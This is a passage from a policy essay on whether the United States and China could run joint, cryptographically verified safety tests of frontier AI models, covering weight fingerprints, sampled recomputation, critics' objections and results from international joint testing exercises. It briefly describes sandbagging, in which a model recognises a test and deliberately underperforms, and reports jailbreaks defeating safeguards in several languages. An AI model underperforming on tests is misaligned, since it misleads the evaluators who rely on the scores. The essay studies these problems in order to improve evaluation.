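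2. **The developer publishes a fingerprint.** It runs the file containing the weights through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string, typically of 64 characters. If the developer changes even one weight, the string comes out completely different. In practice, nobody can work back from the string to the weights or build a second model with the same string. The institute publishes a fingerprint of its questions too, so that it can't swap in harder ones later.
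3. **The data centre loads both files.** They arrive encrypted, and the machines unlock them only inside the sealed environment. The machines then recalculate both fingerprints and stop if either one differs from the published string.
4. **The test runs and only the score leaves.** The model solves 14 tasks. The machines report that number with the two fingerprints, then erase the weights, the questions and the record of what the model typed.
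5. **The institute later checks the product.** Once the model is on sale, the institute has to confirm that customers are getting the model with the published fingerprint.

The score reveals very little about the weights. A number between 0 and 200 contains less than eight bits of information, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, contains eight trillion. A dishonest tester could still learn something sensitive by running many small tests, each designed to reveal one fact about the model. The developer could learn about the test questions in the same way. The two sides would therefore have to limit the number of runs and approve the software for each one.

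The final step, matching the fingerprint to the product, is the hardest because the institute can't calculate the fingerprint of a model it reaches only over the internet. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) mentions two techniques for checking that a computer is running only permitted models. One uses zero-knowledge proofs, which include Anthropic's zkSNARK. The developer would send a proof with each response, and the institute would check it against the fingerprint.

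The other technique is sampled recomputation. The institute could buy answers as an ordinary customer and send a random selection to the data centre, which would run the same prompts through the tested model and compare the results. If the developer secretly used a different model for 1% of its answers, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it did so for 0.1% of answers, the institute would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. These figures assume that the comparison always detects a substitute. The developer would have to disclose the settings used for each answer, and the comparison would have to allow for small numerical differences between chips.

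Erasing the record of the test also prevents anyone from investigating errors afterward. If a simulated server crashed halfway through, for example, the model would fail those tasks and look safer than it is. The two sides could reduce this risk by rehearsing on an open-weight model, whose full record both could read, before loading the closed one.

### What a verified score proves

If everything works, the Chinese institute knows that the model with the published fingerprint solved 14 of the 200 tasks under the agreed conditions, and that the answers it checked came from the same model. This is much better evidence than a company's press release because the developer can't invent a score, test a weak model and sell a strong one, or secretly retrain the model after the test. Any retraining would change the fingerprint and require a new test.

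A verified result does not show that the test was good. The 200 tasks might be too easy or have little to do with the attacks that criminals attempt, and the agreed tools might be too poor to bring out the model's full ability. The cryptography would not reveal these flaws, so officials might trust the result more than they should.

*Position* (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. Drawing on cases from the EU, the United States, Asia and international bodies, it argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands. It calls for "mechanistic" evidence from inside the model, and notes that hardware checks and site inspections mainly cover the infrastructure around it. Mechanistic evidence would help with sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, because the data centre would certify the low score as authentic.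 Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of model evaluation. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board judged in 2025 that methods for understanding a model's inner workings were not yet good enough to prove anything reliably to another party.

A verified score also does not show whether the developer has a stronger model that it did not submit. Harack and colleagues refer to an "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims. A developer can prove that a model was tested by producing the result, but to prove that it has no other model, it would have to account for all its computers. Inspectors who checked this would be monitoring the developer's computing power, which goes far beyond checking an evaluation. Auditors could more easily ask staff which models the company uses internally and compare the answers with its records, though this would be a weaker safeguard.

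The product might also differ from the tested model in ways the fingerprint doesn't capture. A company could connect the same weights to better hacking tools or combine them with a second model. To cover these changes, the developer would have to include the surrounding software in the fingerprint, and would then need a new test almost every time it updated the product.

Verification would also be less useful for open-weight models, which outsiders can already test themselves. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint of such a model, but users can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards, after which the original score no longer applies. These methods would be most useful for closed models, so at present China would probably learn more from them than the United States.

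### How ready the tools are

The parts of this example are at very different stages of development.

| Component | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | Ready, since ordinary software already uses the same calculation |
| Tamper-evident records | The basic method is established, but Dong considers the tools and rules for verifiable safety unsettled |
| Outside audits | Possible now, but *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for many more auditors, credible oversight of them and clear liability rules |
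| Confidential test on existing chips | Possible now, but not secure against every state |
| Proof that a response came from a given model | Active research, with progress that Anthropic reported in November |
| Sampled recomputation | Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips |
| Mutually verified data centre | A proposal that would take years of serious work |

Experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to develop hardware specifically for verification. In 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board cited estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. More people have since started to build and attack such systems. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure.

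The most useful of these efforts may be one at a startup called Lucid Computing. According to Amodo, Lucid has fitted verification equipment to racks of Nvidia H100 chips and lets a government-funded red team attack it. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. A public record of failed and successful attacks is important because a verification system tested only by its inventors would not persuade a rival government.

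David (in Somerville) (2026), in the blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, concluded on 1 December that the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy today". David, who acknowledges not being an expert, was writing about a treaty to pause the training of new models, which would require much more than checking a test. A mistake in verifying such a treaty could let a country secretly train a dangerous model. If one country cheats on a single evaluation, the other is roughly where it would have been without verification, provided it did not rely too heavily on the result. The two countries could therefore start using imperfect tools for evaluations earlier than for a treaty.

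American and Chinese institutes could begin by including the fingerprint of the tested model with each test result they publish. This would take almost no effort and reveal no secrets. The fingerprint would prevent a developer from later claiming that the institute had tested a different version, and it would give future inspectors something to compare with the developer's files, though it would not prove that the result was honest.

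The official dialogue would be an obvious place to discuss the rest. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts and calls for the technical work to start now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. The exchange of best practices that Bessent expects would not require either country to prove its results.

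Someone also has to build checking tools that both countries trust. One of the most advanced proof systems currently comes from Anthropic, whose own claims it might be used to check, so Chinese officials would have good reason to examine it closely before relying on it. Shih and colleagues emphasize research and development that both sides trust. Engineers from the two countries could develop the checking software openly and try to break each other's work, using a small open-weight model that neither side needs to protect.

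## The case for refusing or postponing joint tests

Some critics think that safety work with a rival helps the rival, and they would object even if both countries trusted the checking tools. American critics fear that China would use joint work to improve its models, break its promises or copy American products. Chinese critics fear tests that American institutions have designed around American companies. These writers mostly object to something broader than joint testing, such as technical cooperation or arms control, and some of their arguments apply to a joint test much better than others.

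### Safety work that also makes models more capable

The clearest American warning is a January 2025 commentary from RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. The commentary begins with a case in which helping a rival made sense. The United States shared the technology for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union to lower the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. The commentary argues that AI safety is different because many techniques for making AI safer can also make it more capable.

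Some safety techniques can also directly serve other purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. A developer can use this to teach a model to respect freedom and equality, or to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. Other safety research later helps make models more capable. Researchers study the inner workings of models mainly to provide evidence that the models are safe, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Such designs are especially useful to Chinese developers, who have trouble getting the best chips.

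The author's remaining example is an evaluation of how well a model can help with cyberattacks, which could also be used to train the model to carry them out. A developer can have its model attempt each task thousands of times, then train it on the attempts that worked.

How much a rival gains depends on which part of the test it receives. A score is almost useless for training. A description of the kinds of attack in the test saves some thinking, while the full set of tasks and the scoring program could be used directly for training. A few hundred tasks are not many to train on, so a method for producing new ones would probably be more useful than the tasks. This is therefore a strong argument against handing over a cyber test, but a much weaker one against running it in a sealed facility that releases only the score.

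The RAND author also worries that better "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials once refused to share permissive action links with Pakistan because they similarly feared that firmer control over its nuclear weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them closer to launch. A more reliable Chinese model might likewise be used in a weapons system for which it was still not reliable enough.

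This worry is reasonable for safety techniques but applies less well to tests. A test that finds a serious flaw gives the developer a reason to slow down. The danger is a test that a model passes too easily, because officials might then trust the model where they should not. The author admits that some non-technical cooperation could have the same effect, so the worry gives little guidance about which kinds of cooperation to avoid.

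The author still accepts a good deal of contact between American and Chinese experts, who could compare risk management frameworks, discuss where to draw red lines, and share what they have learned from setting up safety institutes. They could also discuss "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises specific safeguards if its models reach a certain level of ability. The United States might learn more than it shares in some of these areas. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers had only discussed. The author also thinks early contact makes later cooperation easier. American and Soviet experts already knew each other when permissive action links came up, and the lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan.

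A joint red-team exercise falls on the technical side of this line, so the commentary is an argument against it. The commentary addresses the reply that China's skilled researchers will eventually discover most of the same things anyway, and argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

The reply is stronger now than in January 2025, when the RAND author could write that the United States "quite clearly leads" in technical safety. Jack Clark reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results for extreme risks now resemble Anthropic's, so Chinese testers have less to gain from seeing an ordinary American test. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), accepts the danger but calls technical talks "delicate but doable". That is convincing for tests of whether a model evades human control, but it doesn't answer the RAND author's objection to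 sharing the best cyber and biology tests, or the elicitation methods that Bucknall and colleagues also consider risky.

### The argument that Beijing would cheat

The RAND author's argument holds even if China keeps every promise. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that China would not. Dodge and Hochberg believe Beijing likes the idea of international controls on AI because it intends to cheat and because, being behind in several critical areas, it gains whenever everyone else slows down.

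Some critics of joint tests argue that American companies would mostly obey an AI agreement because American authorities enforce treaties at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side did not comply. They compare the violations they expect from China to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet record on nuclear arms control. They add that a government willing to break an agreement can use it to learn about the other side's systems.

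Dodge and Hochberg also cite Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 plan for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Some of the technology and trained people later ended up in weapons programmes. They consider AI almost impossible to inspect, because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any visible change for an inspector to find. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing these two arguments, and that they edited it. They would rather deny China chips, cloud computing, software and talent for as long as possible.

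The argument was made against arms control and international AI governance, without discussing joint tests, so some of it doesn't apply here. A joint test doesn't limit what either country may build, so China could not get ahead by secretly breaking a limit. Inspectors can also test one model without accounting for everything a country does with AI. But a Chinese developer could submit a weakened version of its model, and Chinese testers could keep prompts they had promised to delete. An American company that did the same would risk prosecution or a lawsuit at home, while a Chinese company acting with Beijing's approval would risk very little. The Atoms for Peace comparison still applies, because testers would take home the skills they learned.

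Treasury Secretary Bessent made a shorter version of the argument on 8 September 2026, as the Center for American Progress reported: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Yet twelve days later he proposed an incident channel to the Chinese in New York, and by November he expected to exchange testing practices with them. Evidently, an official can believe that China would break a promise to stop and still see some use in narrower cooperation.

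Two replies address the incentives. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a safety pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and if each side had enough confidence that the other was constrained too.

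A calculation with invented numbers shows where these writers disagree with Dodge and Hochberg. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing ahead while the other side holds back at 3, both sides racing at 2, and holding back alone at 0. If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above two-thirds, so better monitoring could change its decision. If racing ahead alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever *p* is, and monitoring helps only if it comes with a penalty.

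Dodge and Hochberg in effect believe that Beijing's values are closer to the second set. Game theory can't prove them wrong, because the disagreement is about what the Chinese leadership wants. Wagman's enforceable brakes would help in either case, but someone has to enforce them against a nuclear power. So the replies don't defeat the argument as it applies to treaties. For joint tests, the two countries can avoid much of the problem by starting where cheating would gain little, for example with an open-weight model and a test that neither side minds exposing.

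### The dispute over copied models

The fear of cheating became more specific on 22 July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A week earlier, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which the Trump administration said had incorporated Fable's outputs. Kratsios presented no evidence for this. The administration also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

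*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a good answer on timing from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Xian pointed out that Fable went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record.

This is strong evidence that Moonshot did not train Kimi K3 mainly on Fable's answers. It is weaker evidence that Moonshot used none of them, because a developer can give a nearly finished model some extra training in less than two weeks. The starting date is also uncertain. Dodge and Hochberg write that Anthropic withdrew Fable from public release in June after a letter from the Commerce Department, which suggests that some customers had used it before July. None of this shows that Moonshot copied anything, and AI researchers disagreed about whether it could have.

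Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the alleged distillation a "heist" of intellectual property. Several AI experts disputed the word "theft", saying on X that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. They may well be right about the law, but that would hardly reassure a developer, and a company can refuse to let a competitor study its model even if everything the competitor might learn is legal to use.

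Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict access to their models in China, and both say the United States must protect its lead, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Both have also called for cooperation with China on safety. Whether these positions are compatible depends on how much a joint test would increase the risk of the models being copied.

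Transcripts from a joint test would be unusually valuable for distillation, because they would record long attempts at difficult attacks by a model with relaxed safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot buy. There would be few of them, since a test with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each would produce only 2,000 transcripts, far fewer than large-scale distillation uses. The developer could reduce the risk by keeping the transcripts and letting the visiting testers read them only on site.

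The political damage is harder to repair. After September's formal accusations of distillation, any official who approved special access for an accused firm would have to justify the decision. A university or government institute would be easier to defend as a partner than a competing developer, though American officials might still suspect that it would pass on what it learned.

### Chinese objections to American standards

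Beijing has its own reasons to refuse joint tests. Dong explains them most carefully, using Anthropic's Mythos as an example. The standards for classifying Mythos as a frontier system with potentially catastrophic risks come mostly from American institutions and were made for American products. When the model is certified as safe, outsiders can hardly tell whether the developer assessed it alone or with those institutions. Some institutions then get full access and others get none, and Dong thinks this depends more on geopolitical camp than on safety record.

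Dong concludes that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" are now also used as tools of industrial policy, to protect chosen companies, control who can enter a market and give export controls "a respectable name". Dong accepts that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks, but objects that when the same words are used both to describe a danger and to justify shutting out a competitor, it is hard to tell which purpose they serve.

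Chinese officials put it more bluntly, with Beijing accusing Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", ABC News reported. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development on safety grounds and for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. The state-run Global Times described it as a "Cold War playbook". The essay does combine safety and containment, as Dong says arguments often do. But Amodei stated both aims openly, so it is poor evidence that safety is merely a cover for containment. He also wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation.

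A test can favour American companies even if the people who write it mean well. Suppose a standard requires developers to watch for misuse after release and cut off dangerous users. OpenAI can do this with a closed model, but a Chinese company that has published its model's weights can't, because anyone may already have a copy. Its model would fail however carefully the company had trained it. An American official could fairly answer that a model nobody can recall is harder to keep safe, but a Chinese official would still have good reason to ask who wrote a rule that favours the way American companies do business.

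Dong's own remedy is independent, jointly designed testing that third parties can repeat. This is the best published reply to the objection, and it would largely solve the problem of who writes the standard, since Chinese scientists could challenge an unfair requirement before it counted against a Chinese model. It would not stop either government from using a fair result to ban a competitor's product, and Dong proposes no limit on such use. Keeping export controls out of the exchange, as MacCarthy and Schonander propose, would help, but Beijing may doubt the separation while trade and finance officials run the dialogue.

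Dong's remedy also strengthens the American objection. To design a test jointly, American experts would have to show Chinese experts its contents, which the RAND author warned against in the case of cyberattacks. If the Americans kept the contents secret, Chinese officials would have to accept a test they had not seen. The two sides could compromise by designing the rules together and writing their own secret questions separately, though each would need some assurance that the other's questions were fair.

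### Preparing now and deciding later

Some of these difficulties may ease with time, which is an argument for postponing joint tests rather than ruling them out. The history of other US–China channels also supports postponement. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. China also left the two countries' defence telephone link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. A joint testing programme would probably stop just as abruptly in a crisis, perhaps after one side had already learned the other's secrets.

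Singer (2026) answers that there will never be a good time for AI diplomacy between the two countries, but that 2026 is much better than 2024. This is a good argument against postponing talks but a less persuasive one for joint tests, because failed talks do little harm, while a leaked model or biology test can't be taken back.

RAND's 2026 paper on contingency frameworks takes a position between refusing joint tests and starting them at once. It is meant to help the United States plan for cooperation it may need later, on the premise that keeping this option open serves American interests, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026). "Assurance" here means producing evidence that an AI system is reliable and safe. A 2025 RAND paper gives a reason not to leave the planning too late. It argued that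 some cooperation would probably leave both countries better placed to avoid bad outcomes, but would not happen by itself.

One argument for postponing joint tests is that both governments should strengthen their own institutions first. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step, an endorsement from two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process". The problem is worse in the United States, where each new administration replaces much of the bureaucracy's leadership. Each government can build this capacity alone, and needs it anyway to test its own companies' models.

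Other preparation needs both countries. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. The body would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Its subgroups would include technical officials and people from industry. The plan doesn't require either side to open a model to the other, but the shared definitions would be useful if they ever decided to. The maritime precedent suggests that such dialogues last longer when meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want the two governments to make a habit of talking before they need to.

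Before a joint test, the two countries could agree on a standard confidentiality contract, choose testers whom both would admit, and practise with an open-weight model. Most of the objections from both sides would not apply to these steps, because they would give away very little. The steps would also reveal practical problems, such as visas or incompatible software, before much depended on solving them.

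The weakness of postponing joint tests is that someone has to decide when to begin them. Relations might improve, or the danger might grow until refusing to cooperate looked riskier than cooperating, for instance if testers in both countries separately found that new models could help a novice make a pathogen. If the governments don't agree beforehand on what would trigger joint testing, they will have to argue about it during the emergency, when past Chinese behaviour suggests that Beijing may not answer calls. A written agreement would not force Beijing to answer, but officials on both sides would at least know why the call was being made.

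## Whether the two countries' tests would measure the same dangers

A trigger for joint testing would be useless if the two countries tested for different dangers, or measured the same danger so differently that neither could interpret the other's results. Testers in both countries now study cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, although their officials rank these dangers differently. Studying the same dangers does not make the scores comparable, and even allied governments have struggled to run the same test the same way.

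### What the two countries' documents had in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) make the most systematic comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. The documents included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports developers publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

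They went through the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two of them then separately graded how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion. Overlap was "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if it partly agreed but had important differences, and "weak" if the two sides mostly understood the topic differently or emphasised different things.

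Only two of the risks, unreliable systems and a lack of transparency towards users, were rated "strong". Dangerous capabilities were rated "moderate", as were two of the policies, model evaluations and adversarial testing. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both countries wanted standardised testing before and after release, but tested for different things. Chinese evaluations focused less on abilities that matter for national security and more on politically sensitive content.

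Two tests on chemical weapons can measure different dangers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology included hazardous chemicals in a safety benchmark, but under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. A content test checks whether a model produces forbidden text, while American policy at the time was more concerned with whether a model helps someone make a weapon more than an internet search would. A model could fail the content test by reciting textbook facts about a poison that give an attacker nothing new, or pass it by refusing to answer, even if it would greatly help anyone who got round its safeguards.

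The comparison has limits. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many from a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. The researchers did not calculate how consistently different readers would label the same passage. They also studied what governments and companies wrote, so the comparison may miss dangers that a company tests for but doesn't write about.

### How the lists have changed since 2024

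Chinese official documents now pay more attention to extreme risks. In 2024, the standards committee TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a draft AI safety standard and then removed the reference. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface of automated, large-scale cyberattacks. It also says that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps at a speed and in a direction that people can't foresee or control, and one of its five principles includes preventing loss of control. The committee drew up the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Four days before the framework's release, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in a headline that the country's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from AI in biology.

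The work of Chinese testers is better evidence than government statements, because a government can name a danger without anyone testing for it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* covers cyberattacks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It does not cover biology, which the laboratory had included in its 2025 framework.

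Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, already applies one set of tests to both countries' models. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, its monitoring platform follows models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, but it had launched a new version of the platform in July, so new tests could account for some of that rise.

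The American list is similar. A report on safeguards by the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are all American companies, concentrates on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour, including systems that improve themselves.

| Subject | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | A main area for the Frontier Model Forum, and tested by the US government | Tested by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
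| Biological and chemical weapons | A main area for the Frontier Model Forum | Tested by Concordia AI, but not among the F1.5 subjects |
| Loss of control | A main area for the Frontier Model Forum, under "autonomous behavior" | Tested by both groups, but officials differ on its priority |
| Persuasion | Not among the Frontier Model Forum's three main areas | Among the F1.5 subjects |
| Political content | The US government measures censorship | Many evaluations check control of sensitive content |

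Persuasion is an example of how quickly these lists can change. Siddiqui and colleagues found that concern about persuasion was widespread in the American documents from 2024, but that the Chinese ones rarely recognized it as a dangerous ability.

The overlap on loss of control is newer and less secure. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a state-affiliated Chinese think tank ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority because the think tank considered it unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models for misuse in cyberattacks and found that most had inadequate safeguards. A speaker in ChinaTalk's May 2026 interview *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen on Beijing's agenda but that the government had not made up its mind about it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that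 Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Officials who believe this might agree to test for loss of control but be slower than Americans to hold back a model over a worrying result.

### Political content

The two governments want opposite results on political content. Chinese regulators expect a model to avoid certain answers about politics. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures how heavily Chinese models censor themselves, so an answer that satisfies a Chinese regulator would probably count against the model in the American test. Technical work would not reconcile these two tests, and a joint programme would do better to leave political content out.

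It may be hard for the two countries to test for the same dangers, because some American analysts treat the Chinese political system itself as the main danger. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) accepted that any capable AI system without adequate safeguards poses risks, but argued that "the most significant risks" come from the political system that builds and uses Chinese models. Tests for cyber or biological misuse would not measure that risk, so a Chinese model could pass every shared test and still be unacceptable to these analysts.

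CAISI also found that the result of a political test can depend on the language used. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An American who tested it only in English and a Chinese colleague who tested it only in Chinese would accurately report very different levels of censorship.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the two governments discuss tests of abilities that matter for national security, including what to test and which thresholds are critical. Standards bodies would handle the safety of ordinary commercial products, including their reliability and robustness. This split would keep most sensitive material in the government channel, but adversarial testing belongs in both, since the methods for attacking a customer-service chatbot also work on a model that could help with weapons.

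### Why one model can get two scores

Suppose the two countries agree to test whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and an American and a Chinese institute run the same 100 tasks on the same model. In this hypothetical example, the American institute records 60 successes and the Chinese institute records 45.

The institutes should first check whether chance could explain the gap, since a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points (√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100) ≈ 0.07), so the 15-point gap is slightly more than two standard errors. If the model's true success rate were the same in both laboratories, a gap this large would appear only about 3% of the time. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the institutes have to compare their procedures.

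Cybench, the hacking test described at the start, has only 40 tasks, so the same percentages would mean 24 successes against 18. The standard error of that 15-point gap is about 11 points, so chance could easily produce it.

Because both institutes used the same tasks, they can learn more by comparing the results task by task. Suppose both solved 40 tasks, the Americans alone solved another 20, and the Chinese alone solved another 5. If each of the 25 disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in 250 comparisons.

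The institutes would then read the records of the 20 tasks. They might find that 8 needed a tool the Chinese institute had not given the model, 6 relied on a file missing from the Chinese machines, and 4 had answers in a format that the American scoring program accepted but the Chinese program rejected. The cause might be unclear for the other 2. If the Chinese institute fixed the three known problems one at a time and every fix worked, its total would rise from 45 to 63. The model's abilities would not have changed, and the remaining gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

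The institutes might not even have tested exactly the same product. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested one Moonshot model in two configurations. In one, Moonshot hosted the model with reasoning on and the provider's filter active. In the other, a different company hosted the official weights with reasoning off and no such filter. Both count as tests of "Kimi K3", but an institute using the first would be testing a finished service, and one using the second would be closer to testing the bare model.

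### What the International Network's joint tests found

The best evidence on how to align tests comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) uses the group's earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a founding member. Neither China nor the United States took part in the Network's second and third joint tests, whose participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain.

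The second test was mostly about language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran the tests. Another AI model and people who knew each language then judged the answers. The safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, and were weakest against jailbreaks.

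The AI judge and the human judges also disagreed on how to score 10.6% of the Mandarin answers and 18.9% of the Japanese ones. Usually, the tested model had begun with a warning but then given harmful help, and the AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning. If one country used human judges and the other used an AI judge, they could get different results from identical answers.

Local law also complicated the scoring. The Canadian institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did. American and Chinese testers would face many more such cases if they defined harm by what is illegal. Defining harm by physical or financial damage instead would help.

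In the third test, the institutes gave the models tools and asked them to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Britain, the EU and Australia ran hacking tasks on two open-weight models. They used a version of Cybench written by CAISI and an easier set of 79 tasks called Intercode. All three first allowed ten attempts at each task, with the same tools and the same limit on how much text the model could process. Each institute then changed some settings to see how this affected the scores.

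The choice of benchmark affected scores the most. In one set of runs, the stronger model solved about two-thirds of the Intercode tasks but about a tenth of the Cybench tasks. If a government announced a "cyber score" without naming the test, the other country would learn almost nothing about the model's abilities.

Several other settings mattered less than the institutes expected. Changing the wording of the instructions had no significant effect. Removing a single tool didn't either, because the models found workarounds, but these took much more work. Without the Python tool, one model used 120 times as much text on Intercode. Doubling the text limit brought almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, clearly lowered the score of one of the two models and hardly affected the other. The institutes therefore recommended quick trials to find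 good settings for each model, so a fair comparison may need different settings for different models.

On about half of the Intercode tasks, each model succeeded on only some of its ten attempts. Two institutes that counted attempts differently, as in the earlier simulated bank example, would therefore report very different scores.

Seah and colleagues found signs of technical faults in the test itself, such as missing files or timeouts, in 13% of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, both models failed all ten attempts, probably because the test machine could not download a file that opened in an ordinary browser. In another, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four failures in ten attempts. A more capable model might have worked around these problems, but an institute that reported only the final score would make the models look less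 dangerous than they were.

Another part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of private information. Two AI judges disagreed with the human judges in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. People also disagreed about whether some tasks were harmful, for example whether a model may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. South Korea and Singapore later ran a two-country test on data leaks, partly to look more closely at such differences in judgement, according to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*.

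Nine participants agreed on common procedures, found most of these problems themselves, and could often say what to change, which is encouraging for the United States and China. But their conditions were easy, because they used models that anyone can download and mainly public tasks, and none of them was trying to hide its abilities from the others. The three institutes in the hacking test also changed different settings after the common start, so the exercise is better evidence of which settings matter than of how closely independent laboratories agree.

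An American and a Chinese institute could do something similar at little risk by running the same public tasks on the same open-weight model, exchanging complete records, and correcting their procedures until their scores agreed. Chemistry laboratories check their instruments in a similar way, by all measuring the same sample. The institutes could then apply the corrected procedures to their own closed models. This would make honestly reported scores much more informative, though it would not prove that either side was honest about those models.

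### Models that recognise tests

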